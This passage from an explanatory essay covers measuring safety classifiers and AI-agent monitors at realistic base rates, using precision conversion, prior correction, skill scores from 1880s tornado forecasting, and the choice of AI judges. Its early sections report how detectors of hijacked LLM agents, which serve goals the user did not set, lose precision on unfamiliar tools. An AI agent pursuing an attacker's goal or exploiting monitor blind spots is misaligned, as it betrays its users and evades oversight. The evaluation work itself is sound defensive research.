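An evaluator who has the false positive rate for each kind of harmless case can correct for this by averaging the rates with weights that match real traffic. For example, if 1% of a company's harmless sessions were of the difficult kind, F would be about 12.1% and precision 11.5%. The evaluator can't make this correction if the benchmark publishes only the pooled rate.

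Changing the whole benchmark had a larger effect. The study also tested AlignmentCheck, a prompt that asks a language model whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. Run on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caught 87% to 88% of attacks on two benchmarks, but it wrongly flagged 31.3% of harmless sessions on the first and 3.8% on the second. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 5.4% at the first benchmark's false positive rate and 32% at the second's. The 32% figure is based on roughly 15 false alarms among 392 harmless sessions, and its 95% interval runs from 20% to 59%.

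A detector's error rates can also change when the agent gets new tools. When the study hid all tool names to simulate an agent whose tools the detectors had never seen, the false positive rate of a small neural network rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. At a 2% attack rate, that increase would cut the network's precision from 24% to at most 3%, even if it caught every attack.

Another detector in the study, which reads the full text of each session, flagged none of the 825 harmless sessions. After no false alarms in n harmless cases, the false positive rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, which here is roughly 0.4%. At a base rate of 0.01%, the detector's precision could be anywhere from 2% to 100%. To show that a filter's false positive rate is below 0.009%, the level at which half of the running example's flags would be real, an evaluator would need at least 33,000 harmless cases without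 a false alarm. This detector had also mostly learned the templates that generated the synthetic sessions, and on the other benchmark it flagged nothing, including the attacks.

Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, report enough numbers to compare a converted benchmark result with the result on real traffic. They trained a self-harm detector on Reddit posts, taking harmful examples from a forum about suicide and harmless ones from a forum for teenagers. On held-out posts, about half of them harmful, the detector had a hit rate of 96.0% and a false positive rate of 1.8%. They then ran it on 20,000 entries from internal logs of people using language models. The published rates imply that 89 of these were harmful, a base rate of 0.45%.

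| | Predicted from the Reddit test | Actual result on the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 85 | 32 |
| Misses | 4 | 57 |
| False alarms | 352 | 74 |
| Precision | 20% | 30% |

Precision was higher than the conversion predicts because the detector flagged far fewer harmless entries than expected. But its detection rate had also fallen, and it missed 64% of the harmful entries, so someone who checked only precision might wrongly conclude that the detector had transferred well. These results are probably also better than they would be on unfiltered logs, since Zhang and Ren excluded ambiguous entries by keeping only those on which all five annotators agreed.

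Zhang and Ren suspected that part of the problem came from differences between human and machine writing. When they had a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts, the hit rate fell to 69.9% while the false positive rate hardly changed. This supports their explanation, although one of the paraphrases they print leaves out much of the original post, so paraphrasing may also have removed some signs of self-harm. Retraining with false alarms from the logs as extra examples improved the result to 83 hits and 18 false alarms. Those examples came from the same logs as the test, so retraining might not help as much on another company's traffic.

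Taking the harmful and harmless training examples from two different Reddit forums is a mistake that King and Zeng (2001) had warned political scientists about in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*. In their example, a study takes its liver cancer patients from a local hospital and its healthy people from the whole population. The two groups differ in who seeks medical care as well as in cancer, and a model trained on them can't separate the two differences. A classifier trained on the two forums may likewise learn to recognise the forum. One remedy they suggest is to take the healthy group from people who had the same test and turned out not to have the disease. For a safety filter, the equivalent would be to take harmful and harmless examples from the same stream of traffic.

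### A field test in Polish

It is possible to avoid the conversion by measuring precision on real traffic. Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, did this for their own Polish-language classifier and several rivals, using 3,000 random prompts from Polish users of language models. Human annotators then judged the prompts that at least one classifier had flagged. The paper reports each classifier's precision and alert rate (the share of prompts flagged), and multiplying these by 3,000 gives the counts:

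| Classifier | Flags | True alerts | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B v1.1 | 85 | 66 | 19 | 77.7% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 141 | 31.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 279 | 13.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 581 | 66 | 515 | 11.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 537 | 42 | 495 | 7.8% |

Bielik Guard, HerBERT-PL-Guard and Qwen3Guard each raised about 65 true alerts, so the large differences in their precision come almost entirely from false alarms. The test can't show whether the three are equally good at finding harm, because the annotators judged each classifier's flags by that classifier's own list of harms, which has five categories for Bielik Guard, nine for Qwen3Guard and 15 for HerBERT-PL-Guard. Bielik Guard and Qwen3Guard each flagged 66 prompts correctly, but these may not be the same prompts. A classifier with a broader list also has more harmful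 prompts to find, so the same number of true alerts may mean a lower hit rate.

Nobody labelled the prompts that every classifier passed, so the paper reports no recall, but its data do give an upper limit for Bielik Guard. An earlier version, with the same categories but a more sensitive threshold for crime, raised 74 true alerts and 36 false ones. At least 74 of the 3,000 prompts were therefore harmful by Bielik Guard's definition, so the current version's recall is at most 66/74, or 89%, and may be much lower.

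In the paper's "FPR" column, Bielik Guard's 0.63% is 19 false positives divided by all 3,000 prompts, whereas a false positive rate divides by the harmless prompts only. The difference is negligible when about 97% of prompts are harmless, but on a balanced test set the same error would halve the rate.

We can convert these results to traffic where harmful prompts are rarer without knowing the hit rate. If the odds of a harmful prompt were a tenth of what they were here, and nothing else changed, the ratio of hits to false alarms would also fall to a tenth. Precision would be about 26% for Bielik Guard, 4.4% for HerBERT-PL-Guard and 1.3% for Qwen3Guard.

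Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested three of these classifiers and their own on public benchmarks and got nearly the opposite ranking. On PolyGuard-PL, a set of 1,725 prompts of which 43.7% are harmful, HerBERT-PL-Guard had an F1 of 0.816, Qwen3Guard 0.766, their own classifier 0.562 and Bielik Guard 0.475. They attribute the reversal to the base rate. A classifier that flags many prompts does well on F1 when almost half of them are harmful but has poor precision when only a few percent are, so both rankings are correct for the data they are based on.

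The base rate can change which classifier has the best F1. On a balanced set, a classifier with a hit rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 10% has an F1 of 0.93, while one with rates of 50% and 0.5% has an F1 of 0.66. At a base rate of 2%, the first classifier's F1 falls to 0.28 and the second's to 0.57. But the base rate alone can't change which classifier has the best precision. The odds that a flagged item is harmful equal the prior odds, which are the same for every classifier, times the ratio of hit rate to false positive rate. The classifier with the highest ratio therefore has the best precision at any base rate.

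The F1 scores and false positive rates from PolyGuard-PL imply an H/F of about 10.7 for HerBERT-PL-Guard, 8.1 for Qwen3Guard and 2.0 for Bielik Guard. At a base rate of 3%, which is a guess at the rate in the field test, these ratios would predict the following:

| Classifier | Precision predicted from PolyGuard-PL | Precision in the field test | False positive rate on PolyGuard-PL | False positive rate in the field test |
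|---|---|---|---|---|
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 25% | 31.6% | 7.0% | about 5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 20% | 11.4% | 8.5% | about 17% |
| Bielik Guard | 6% | 77.7% | 19.7% | about 0.6% |

The conversion is tolerable for HerBERT-PL-Guard but useless for Bielik Guard, whose false positive rate was about thirty times as high on the benchmark as in the field test. One reason is that Górski and colleagues refitted Bielik Guard's thresholds on another dataset, while the field test used the defaults. Another is that PolyGuard-PL labels prompts with categories close to those HerBERT-PL-Guard was trained on, while the field test scored each classifier by its own rules. The harmless prompts also differed. The two papers don't show how much each difference contributed.

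With the threshold held fixed, the false positive rate of Górski and colleagues' own classifier varied with the harmless cases it was tested on. It wrongly flagged 5.5% of the safe text in their validation data, but between 10.2% and 85.5% of the negative class in four public benchmarks. The highest figure came from a set of social media posts that moderators had left up, many of them full of profanity. Another benchmark, Gadzi Język, has 520 harmful prompts and no harmless ones, so it gives no false positive rate to convert. When Górski and colleagues chose thresholds by F1 on that set, their classifier flagged every piece of safe text they tried.

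### Correcting predicted probabilities

A classifier that gives a probability of harm has the same problem one message at a time. If its training data was half harmful, a score of 0.99 means a 99% chance of harm among messages that are half harmful. To find out what it means in real traffic, let x be the content of a message. Bayes' rule in odds form is

odds of harm given x = p/(1 − p) × L(x)

where L(x) is the probability of seeing x among harmful messages divided by its probability among harmless ones. L(x) plays the part that H/F played for a flag, and under Elkan's assumption it is the same in training and in traffic. If a share q of the training data was harmful, the classifier's score s satisfies

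s/(1 − s) = q/(1 − q) × L(x)

Dividing one equation by the other removes L(x), which nobody could have measured directly, and leaves the corrected score s′:

s′/(1 − s′) = s/(1 − s) × [p/(1 − p)] / [q/(1 − q)]

When s = 0.99, q = 0.5 and p = 0.0001, multiplying the odds of 99 to 1 by 1/9,999 gives odds of 0.0099, or a probability of about 1%. Axelsson gets the same result from the same numbers for a medical test.

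| Score from balanced training data | Probability at a base rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 0.98% |
| 0.999 | 9.1% |
| 0.9999 | 50% |

Elkan proves this result as a theorem for any pair of base rates. King and Zeng give the version for logistic regression, which they call prior correction. They wanted to make it cheaper to study wars. Their data had 303,814 records, each a pair of countries in one year, and only 1,042 of these pairs were at war. A researcher could keep all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, fit the model, and then subtract one constant from its intercept:

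ln[((1 − p)/p) × (q/(1 − q))]

Only the intercept of the logistic regression needs to change. For a model trained on balanced data and used at a base rate of 0.01%, the correction subtracts ln 9,999, or about 9.2, from the intercept. The alternative is to weight each harmful training example by p/q and each harmless one by (1 − p)/(1 − q), where p is the base rate in real traffic and q is the harmful share of the training data. King and Zeng prefer weighting in most cases, provided the standard errors are also corrected, because it works better when the model has the wrong form.

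Prior correction changes a classifier's scores but keeps the messages in the same order, so AUROC stays the same and the classifier gets no better at finding harm. A threshold of 0.5 after the correction flags the same messages as a threshold of 0.9999 before it. The correction prevents someone from reading an uncorrected score of 0.99 as near-certainty and suspending an account.

The formula also requires accurate original probabilities, to several decimal places when the base rate is low. Suppose that, on balanced data, messages with a score of 0.9999 are actually harmful 99% of the time. That error of about one percentage point is too small for an ordinary calibration test to detect. In real traffic, the corrected score would be 50% and the true probability 1%. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a common family of classifiers, tends to give scores too close to 0 or 1. The reasoning classifiers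 that Chegini and colleagues tested had a similar fault, scoring their mistakes as high as their correct answers. For classifiers like these, measuring how often flagged messages in real traffic are harmful is safer than trusting the formula.

Training on data with the natural base rate avoids the correction but can introduce a smaller error. King and Zeng show that logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events when the training data contains few of them. In a simplified case, they estimate that the fitted intercept is too low by about 0.5 divided by the number of rare events. The error is trivial with 100 harmful examples, but with five the predicted odds are about 10% too low, however many harmless examples there are.

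### Average precision at a stated base rate

The conversion so far needs a threshold. Evaluators who want to compare rankings before choosing one can apply it to the area under the precision-recall curve, which they usually compute as average precision. The ordinary calculation goes down the ranking from the highest score, notes the precision each time it reaches a harmful case, and averages these values. To get the figure for another base rate, the evaluator works out H and F at each of those points and replaces the observed precision with the converted one:

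average precision at p = Σ (increase in H) × Hp / (Hp + F(1 − p))

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* reports average precision at attack rates from 1% to 10%. The logistic regression with an AUROC of 0.879 has an average precision of 0.523 at a 10% attack rate, 0.232 at 2% and 0.156 at 1%, where a random ranking would score about 0.01. Average precision can also rank detectors differently from AUROC. AlignmentCheck, run on an open Llama model, had a higher AUROC than a simpler logistic regression that ignores tool names (0.856 against 0.830) but a lower average precision at a 2% attack rate (0.089 against 0.152).

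An evaluator could get a similar number by discarding attacks until they make up only 2% of the test set. With 825 harmless sessions, that would leave about 17 attacks. An earlier version of the study did this, and its interval for the logistic regression was about two and a half times as wide.

The recalculation becomes unreliable when the test set is far too small for the stated base rate. For example, suppose a test set has four harmful messages and 1,000 harmless ones, and 0, 1, 5 and 50 harmless messages score above the first, second, third and fourth highest-scoring harmful messages. Average precision is 0.53 on the test set and 0.27 when recalculated for a base rate of 0.01%. Nearly all of the 0.27 comes from the top harmful message, which counts as 100% precision because none of the 1,000 harmless messages scored above it. If one had, the recalculated average precision would be about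 0.02. The study stopped at an attack rate of 1% because its test pool was too small to go lower.

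## Skill scores: removing what chance would have got right

Converting a result to the real base rate gives a realistic precision, but it doesn't show how much of a classifier's success is due to chance. A filter that flags a few messages at random will sometimes catch a harmful one. A skill score subtracts the success expected by chance and rescales the result so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect record gets 1. Most of the skill scores in use today come from a debate in the 1880s about how to score tornado forecasts.

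### Finley's tornado forecasts

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued twice-daily forecasts of whether a tornado would strike each of 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results for March to May:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast "tornado"** | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| **Forecast "no tornado"** | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
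| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right on 2,708 of the 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. Two months after these results appeared, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%.

By that comparison Finley did worse than someone who knew nothing. But Finley had also warned of 28 of the 51 tornadoes, and Gilbert worked out how many of those 28 hits luck could explain. Tornadoes occurred on 51/2,803 of the occasions, or 1.8%. If Finley had scattered 100 tornado forecasts at random, about 1.8% of them would have come true. In terms of the four counts, with n for their total, the expected number of chance hits is

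e = (a + b)(a + c)/n = 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8

Finley had about 15 times as many hits as that, so the forecasts showed skill. Beh (2024) points out in *Looking Into the i of the Storm* that e is the count statisticians now expect in a table whose rows and columns are unrelated. Histories of statistics usually credit that line of work to Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who came later.

### Five ways to correct for chance

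The general form of a skill score is

skill = (score − score by chance) / (perfect score − score by chance)

The simplest choice is to put accuracy into it. Random forecasts with Finley's totals would have got 1.8 tornado forecasts right and 2,703 × 2,752/2,803 = 2,653.8 of the "no tornado" forecasts, which makes 2,655.6 altogether. The skill score is therefore

(2,708 − 2,655.6) / (2,803 − 2,655.6) = 52.4/147.4 = 0.355

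The Heidke skill score measures how many fewer errors a set of forecasts contains than random forecasts would. Random forecasts would have contained about 147 errors and Finley's contained 95, which is 36% fewer. Someone who always forecasts "no tornado" scores 0. The score is named for Heidke's 1926 paper, although the mathematician M. H. Doolittle had published it in 1888. It is also commonly used, under the name Cohen's kappa, to measure how well two human annotators agree.

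Gilbert instead started by leaving out the correct negatives. The threat score, a/(a+b+c), is the number of hits divided by the number of occasions on which a tornado was forecast, observed or both. For Finley's forecasts it is 28/123, or 0.228. Gilbert then subtracted the 1.8 hits expected by chance from both the numerator and denominator, which gives 26.2/121.2, or 0.216. Meteorologists call the result the Gilbert skill score or, more often, the equitable threat score.

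The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce imagined two forecasters sharing the work. One is infallible and makes a share i of the forecasts. The other knows nothing about the weather and says "tornado" at random, at some fixed rate y. Between them they would have these two rates:

H = i + (1 − i)y

F = (1 − i)y

Subtracting the second line from the first gives i = H − F. Finley's hit rate was 0.549 and his false positive rate was 0.026, so his Peirce skill score is 0.523. He did as well as a partnership in which the infallible forecaster made 52% of the forecasts. Medical researchers call this score Youden's J, and some meteorologists call it the true skill statistic. Balanced accuracy, the average of H and 1 − F, is (J + 1)/2, so it ranks classifiers in the same order as J.

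The Clayton skill score reverses the comparison. It is the share of tornado forecasts that came true minus the share of "no tornado" forecasts followed by a tornado, a/(a+b) − c/(c+d). For Finley's forecasts, the score is 0.280 − 0.009 = 0.271.

Doolittle's first score, from 1885, is the product of Peirce's and Clayton's scores, or 0.142 here. Murphy notes that it equals the square of the ordinary correlation coefficient between forecasts and events. Squaring removes the sign, so a forecaster who was always wrong would get a perfect 1. Machine-learning researchers use the unsquared version, the Matthews correlation, which is 0.377 for Finley and would be −1 for that forecaster.

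None of these scores gives the chance that a warning is right, though they are easy to misread that way. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian weather research centre, makes this mistake with a related measure, the odds ratio ad/bc. It puts the odds that a tornado forecast would be a hit at roughly 45 to 1, when they were actually 28 to 72. The figure of 45 is those actual odds divided by the odds of a tornado after a "no tornado" forecast, which were tiny.

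### Why one filter gets such different scores

The filter in the running example has 90 hits, 10 misses and about 5,000 false alarms in a million messages. The table gives its scores beside Finley's.

| Score | Formula | Modern name | Finley | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat score | a/(a+b+c) | Critical success index | 0.228 | 0.018 |
| Gilbert | (a−e)/(a+b+c−e) | Equitable threat score | 0.216 | 0.018 |
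| Heidke | 2(ad−bc)/[(a+b)(b+d)+(a+c)(c+d)] | Cohen's kappa | 0.355 | 0.034 |
| Peirce | a/(a+c) − b/(b+d) | Youden's J | 0.523 | 0.895 |
| Clayton | a/(a+b) − c/(c+d) | | 0.271 | 0.018 |
| Doolittle's product | Peirce × Clayton | Matthews correlation, squared | 0.142 | 0.016 |
| Square root of the product | (ad−bc)/√[(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)] | Matthews correlation | 0.377 | 0.126 |

The filter does far better than Finley on the Peirce score and far worse on all the others. The Heidke and Peirce scores have the same numerator, the number of messages labeled correctly beyond what chance would achieve, but different denominators. A filter that flagged 5,090 messages at random would catch about half a harmful message on average. The real filter labels about 179 more messages correctly than the random one, with 89.5 extra hits and 89.5 extra correct negatives.

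The Heidke score divides the 179 by 5,188, the number of errors that 5,090 random flags would produce. The Peirce score divides it by 200, which is about the number of errors that 100 random flags would produce (100 false alarms and 100 misses). It uses 100 flags because a perfect filter would flag only the 100 harmful messages. The filter therefore has a Heidke score of 179/5,188 = 0.034 and a Peirce score of 179/200 = 0.895.

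The gap therefore comes from overflagging. Finley forecast about twice as many tornadoes as occurred, while the filter flags 51 times as many messages as are harmful. Ebert and Milne (2022) prove in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* that a classifier that beats chance on a minority class has a higher Peirce score than Heidke score exactly when its false alarms outnumber its misses. If the filter had raised 10 false alarms, matching its 10 misses, its Peirce, Heidke, Clayton and Matthews scores would all have been 0.90.

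The table also shows that correcting for chance makes little difference at this base rate. Chance accounts for only half a hit, so the equitable threat score is almost the same as the threat score, and the Heidke score (0.034) is almost the same as the filter's F1 (0.035). The correction matters more on an enriched test set. A classifier that flags everything in a balanced set has a threat score of 0.5, but its Heidke, Peirce and equitable threat scores are all 0.

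Doolittle had a low opinion of the score now named after Heidke, mainly because it averaged success at two very different kinds of forecast. Removing chance from the average, Doolittle wrote, "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". The German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen thought no single number could express the worth of a set of predictions, and recommended publishing a table of what weather followed each forecast.

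### Equitability

One formal test of a skill score is whether luck can raise it. Hogan, Ferro and colleagues (2010), in *Equitability Revisited*, start from a definition of an equitable score that two other meteorologists, Gandin and Murphy, proposed in 1992. It has two requirements:

1. All random forecasters get the same expected score, including those who always give the same forecast.
2. The score is a weighted sum of the four counts, with weights that depend on nothing in the table except the base rate.

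The first requirement prevents a skilled classifier from ranking below a useless one. On a balanced test set, a filter with a hit rate of 45% and a false positive rate of 5% has a threat score of 0.43, while a filter that flags everything has a threat score of 0.5. Their Peirce scores are 0.40 and 0, respectively.

Only the Peirce score, or a rescaled version of it, meets both requirements. The Heidke score meets the first, and Hogan and colleagues argue that the second is unnecessary. The equitable threat score, despite its name, fails both. Suppose that two of four messages are harmful and a filter flags two at random. It flags both harmful messages one time in six, one of them four times in six, and neither one time in six. The equitable threat scores for these results are 1, 0 and −1/3, which average 0.11 over the six cases. The Peirce scores are 1, 0 and −1, which average 0.

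This flaw matters little in practice for a safety classifier, because the expected score for random guessing falls below 0.01 once the sample is larger than about 30. The equitable threat score also equals Heidke/(2 − Heidke), so the two scores always rank classifiers the same way.

Equitability is also a weak guarantee because it stops a random forecaster from gaining by changing how often to forecast the event, but a forecaster with real skill may still be able to gain by hedging. Hogan and colleagues also point out that, for a given base rate, it takes two numbers to describe a table of forecasts. They advise reporting a measure of bias with any skill score. One such measure is the number of flags divided by the number of harmful cases, which is 51 for the filter.

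### The case that only the Peirce score will do

Ebert and Milne, at the University of Stirling, set three conditions for a measure of skill at forecasting rare and severe events. They argue that Peirce's score is the only one in the forecasting literature that meets them.

Their first condition is that the score must correct for chance, which rules out accuracy. They also fault F1 and the threat score because the value each gives to random guessing varies between datasets.

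The second, direction of fit, comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. A mismatch between the basket and the list is the shopper's mistake, while a mismatch between the basket and the record is the detective's. A forecaster's job, like the detective's, is to match the world, so a score should hold the actual events fixed and measure how well the forecasts fit them. The Peirce score does this because both of its rates are shares of what actually happened. The Clayton score holds the forecasts fixed instead, and F1 and Doolittle's product mix the two directions.

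They call the Heidke score incoherent on this point. The score compares Finley with a forecaster who made no errors, but it calculates the allowance for chance as if that forecaster had issued 100 tornado forecasts, as Finley did. There were only 51 tornadoes, so anyone who issued 100 tornado forecasts would have made at least 49 errors.

Third, the score must treat a miss as worse than a false alarm, since failing to warn of an avalanche usually does more damage than warning of one that doesn't come. They illustrate this with two sets of forecasts:

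| | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct negatives | Peirce | Heidke | Clayton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 500 | 0.823 | 0.619 | 0.498 |
| Forecast B | 5 | 1 | 5 | 500 | 0.498 | 0.619 | 0.823 |

Both are 98.8% accurate, but only the Peirce score ranks A, which has fewer misses, above B.

The example is weaker than it looks because the two forecasters faced different events, six in A and ten in B. Under the second condition, a fair comparison should use the same events for both. If A had faced B's ten events, with one miss and five false alarms, the Heidke scores would have been 0.744 for A and 0.619 for B, so A would have ranked first on that score too. An appendix to the same paper proves more generally that, for rare events, an extra miss lowers the Heidke score more than an extra false alarm does.

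Another problem with the Peirce score is that it weights errors entirely by how rare the event is. Each miss lowers the score by 1/(a+c) and each false alarm lowers it by 1/(b+d), so a miss counts 54 times as much as a false alarm in Finley's data and 9,999 times as much in the running example. A filter for mild insults and a filter for bomb-making instructions would have the same weights if the two kinds of content were equally rare. Ebert and Milne acknowledge that the weighting would become a liability for severe events that are common.

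The choice of score can change which warning threshold looks best. One avalanche forecasting method looks up the most similar past days and issues a warning if at least k of them had avalanches. On Swiss data with a base rate of 7%, the Peirce score is highest at k = 2 and the Heidke score at k = 3. On Scottish data with a base rate of 20%, the Peirce score is highest at k = 3 and the Heidke score at k = 5. At least 70% of the Swiss warnings were false at every setting.

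That doesn't trouble them, because they reject precision as a measure of skill. They say it fails all three conditions and shouldn't even break a tie between two forecasts with equal Peirce scores; they use accuracy for that. They accept that the Peirce score encourages more overforecasting than the Heidke score, and that forecasters who issue too many false warnings may lose the public's trust. But they treat this as a separate issue, because they are judging a forecast's quality, not its value to the people who use it. A team that runs a safety filter has to consider both quality and value.

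### Balanced accuracy for choosing AI judges

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), mainly at Meta, reach a similar conclusion in *Balanced Accuracy*, but they start from the problem of how to choose a judge. A judge is a classifier, often a language model, that labels other models' responses so that developers can compare how often each model breaks a policy.

Suppose a share x of a model's responses are violations. The judge will flag

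y = Hx + F(1 − x) = F + (H − F)x

If two models' true rates differ by Δx, the judge will measure a difference of (H − F)Δx, or JΔx. A judge with a J of 0.5 would measure a true gap of two percentage points as a gap of one. They recommend choosing the judge with the highest J and reporting it as balanced accuracy, because its 0-to-1 scale is familiar.

They reject F1, accuracy and Cohen's kappa because all three depend on the base rate. They add that kappa measures agreement between annotators, which is irrelevant when the true labels are known.

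Their evidence is two real comparisons and a simulation. In the first comparison, 8.3% of 1,000 responses were violations. Judge A caught 76% of them and wrongly flagged 15% of the rest, while judge B caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. B scores higher on accuracy and F1, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy, by 0.81 to 0.75. In the second, 20% of the 1,000 responses broke a formatting rule. Judge A caught 25% of them and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the rest, while judge B caught 20% and wrongly flagged none. A again scores higher on balanced accuracy, by 0.61 to 0.60, and they call A the correct choice.

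The second verdict looks wrong. The size of the measured gap matters, but so does the noise that false alarms add. Suppose the two models break the rule 18% and 22% of the time. Judge A measures a gap of 0.9 points and judge B one of 0.8 points, but A's measurements vary more from sample to sample, so A needs about a third more responses to detect the difference with the same confidence. If the true rates were 1% and 2%, A would need about seven times as many responses as B. In the first comparison, the two judges are nearly equal on this test.

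The simulation does account for noise. It drew 100,000 random scenarios, each with three judges and five models, and checked whether each metric picked the judge that ranked the models best:

| Metric | Picked the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Balanced accuracy also had the smallest loss when violations made up only 0.5% to 5% of the labelled test set. But the models' violation rates ranged from 1% to 50%, and the simulated judges' hit rates and false positive rates were drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, so on average a judge wrongly flagged half of all harmless responses. The main text and the appendix also give different sample sizes for the same results. The results are good evidence for using balanced accuracy to choose between judges of common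 behaviour, but they provide little evidence about harms that appear in one response in 10,000, where nearly all of a judge's flags may be false alarms, which then cause most of the noise.

Collot and colleagues acknowledge that the judge with the highest balanced accuracy may have lower precision than another judge, and advise looking at the four counts as well. They also assume that a judge has the same error rates on every model. This assumption fails if the judge favours responses from models related to itself.

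### A high score when 98% of alerts are false

The filter in the running example has a Peirce score of 0.895 and a balanced accuracy of 0.95, but 98% of its alerts are false. Peirce's two forecasters show how a filter can score this well when most of its alerts are false. An infallible filter classifies 895,000 of the million messages, and a second filter flags 4.8% of the other 105,000 at random, which is enough to produce all 5,000 false alarms.

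Low precision is a problem for a filter whose flags go to human reviewers, though not necessarily for a judge, since nobody acts on its individual flags. Choosing a filter by its Peirce score can make the problem worse. Suppose a second filter catches all 100 harmful messages but wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. Its Peirce score is 0.90, slightly better than the first filter's, but it raises about 100,000 false alarms instead of 5,000. Its precision is 0.1% instead of 1.8%, and its Heidke score is 0.002 instead of 0.034. Using accuracy as a tiebreaker wouldn't help, because the Peirce scores aren't tied.

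The same thing happens when a team uses the Peirce score to set a threshold, as Collot and colleagues recommend for judges. Take a message that has a probability x of being harmful, in traffic of N messages with base rate p. Flagging it adds x to the expected number of hits and 1 − x to the expected number of false alarms. The hit rate rises by x/(pN) and the false positive rate by (1 − x)/((1 − p)N), so the Peirce score goes up if

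x/p > (1 − x)/(1 − p)

which simplifies to x > p. To get the highest possible Peirce score, a team must flag every message that is more likely than average to be harmful.

*Why do some probabilistic forecasts lack reliability?* (Kubo, 2019) proves that a well-calibrated forecaster gets its highest Peirce score when the threshold equals the base rate, and checks this on ten published models that forecast solar flares. For the six models with fairly good calibration, the threshold with the highest Peirce score was within 0.05 of the base rate. For the four with poor calibration, it was between 0.15 and 0.39 away. This gives evaluators a quick test, because a classifier whose Peirce score peaks far from the base rate can't be well calibrated. A peak at the base rate doesn't prove good calibration, since Kubo also constructs a badly calibrated forecaster whose score peaks there.

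At a base rate of 0.01%, the rule flags a message with a 1 in 5,000 chance of being harmful. Among messages just above the threshold, reviewers would read nearly 10,000 harmless ones for each harmful one. This makes sense only for a team that considers a miss about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Any other team should set its threshold according to how bad it considers each kind of error.

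## Comparing classifiers across events of different rarity

Evaluators often need to compare scores for harms that differ in rarity. A team may want to know whether its filter is worse at finding detailed weapons instructions than dangerous requests in general, or whether it has become worse since harmful messages became less common. Most of the scores covered so far can mislead the team because they tend to shrink as events get rarer. Meteorologists had this problem with heavy rain, and between 2008 and 2011 they designed new scores to fix it.

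### Why scores shrink for rarer weather

Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, checked 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. They counted each total above a chosen level as an event, and repeated the scoring at higher and higher levels. The equitable threat score and the Peirce score both fell towards zero, for the UK Met Office's forecasts and also for persistence forecasts, which repeat the previous six hours' rain. But the odds ratio for the Met Office forecasts rose, which suggests that heavy rain can be forecast, although the other two scores could be read as showing that it can't.

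The algebra explains the fall. Let B be the frequency bias, the number of warnings divided by the number of events. The false positive rate is then

F = (B − H) × p/(1 − p)

If B stays within limits, F goes to zero with the base rate p, whatever the forecaster's skill. The two scores become

Peirce = H − F, which approaches H

equitable threat score = (H − Bp) / (1 + B − H − Bp), which approaches H/(1 + B − H)

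Both scores therefore end up following the hit rate, and they fall to zero if it does. The hit rate could in principle level off above zero, but Stephenson and colleagues wrote that nobody had documented this for a weather forecasting system.

Consider an invented forecaster who issues exactly as many warnings as there are events, and whose hit rate is the fourth root of the base rate:

| Base rate | Hit rate | Hits compared with chance | Peirce | Equitable threat score |
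|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 5.6 times | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 1% | 32% | 32 times | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 0.1% | 18% | 178 times | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.01% | 10% | 1,000 times | 0.10 | 0.05 |

By the last row the forecaster gets 1,000 times as many hits as luck would give, but both scores look poor.

The result depends on the assumption that warnings stay in proportion to events. Baggio and Muzy (2026), in *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, drop this assumption and get the opposite result. In their model, the weather is the sum of a predictable part and random noise, and the forecaster warns whenever the chance of the event is above its base rate, the threshold that maximises the Peirce score. If the forecaster knows the true probabilities, the Peirce score tends to 1 as events get rarer. When the two parts vary equally, the score is 0.58 at a base rate of 10% and 0.90 at 0.01%, but the number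 of warnings per event rises from 3 to about 600.

### The extreme dependency score

Stephenson and colleagues decided to measure how fast the hit rate falls. They assumed that for rare events it follows a power law, H ≈ κp^δ, where κ is a constant. If δ is 0, the hit rate doesn't fall at all. If δ is 1, it falls as fast as the hit rate of random guesses. Their extreme dependency score (EDS) is

EDS = 2 ln((a + c)/n) / ln(a/n) − 1 = (ln p − ln H) / (ln p + ln H)

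where n is the number of forecasts and ln is the natural logarithm, although any base gives the same answer. As p gets smaller, κ stops mattering and the score approaches (1 − δ)/(1 + δ). That is 1 if the hit rate holds steady and 0 if it falls like a random guesser's. The invented forecaster has δ = 1/4 and an EDS of 0.60 in every row of the table.

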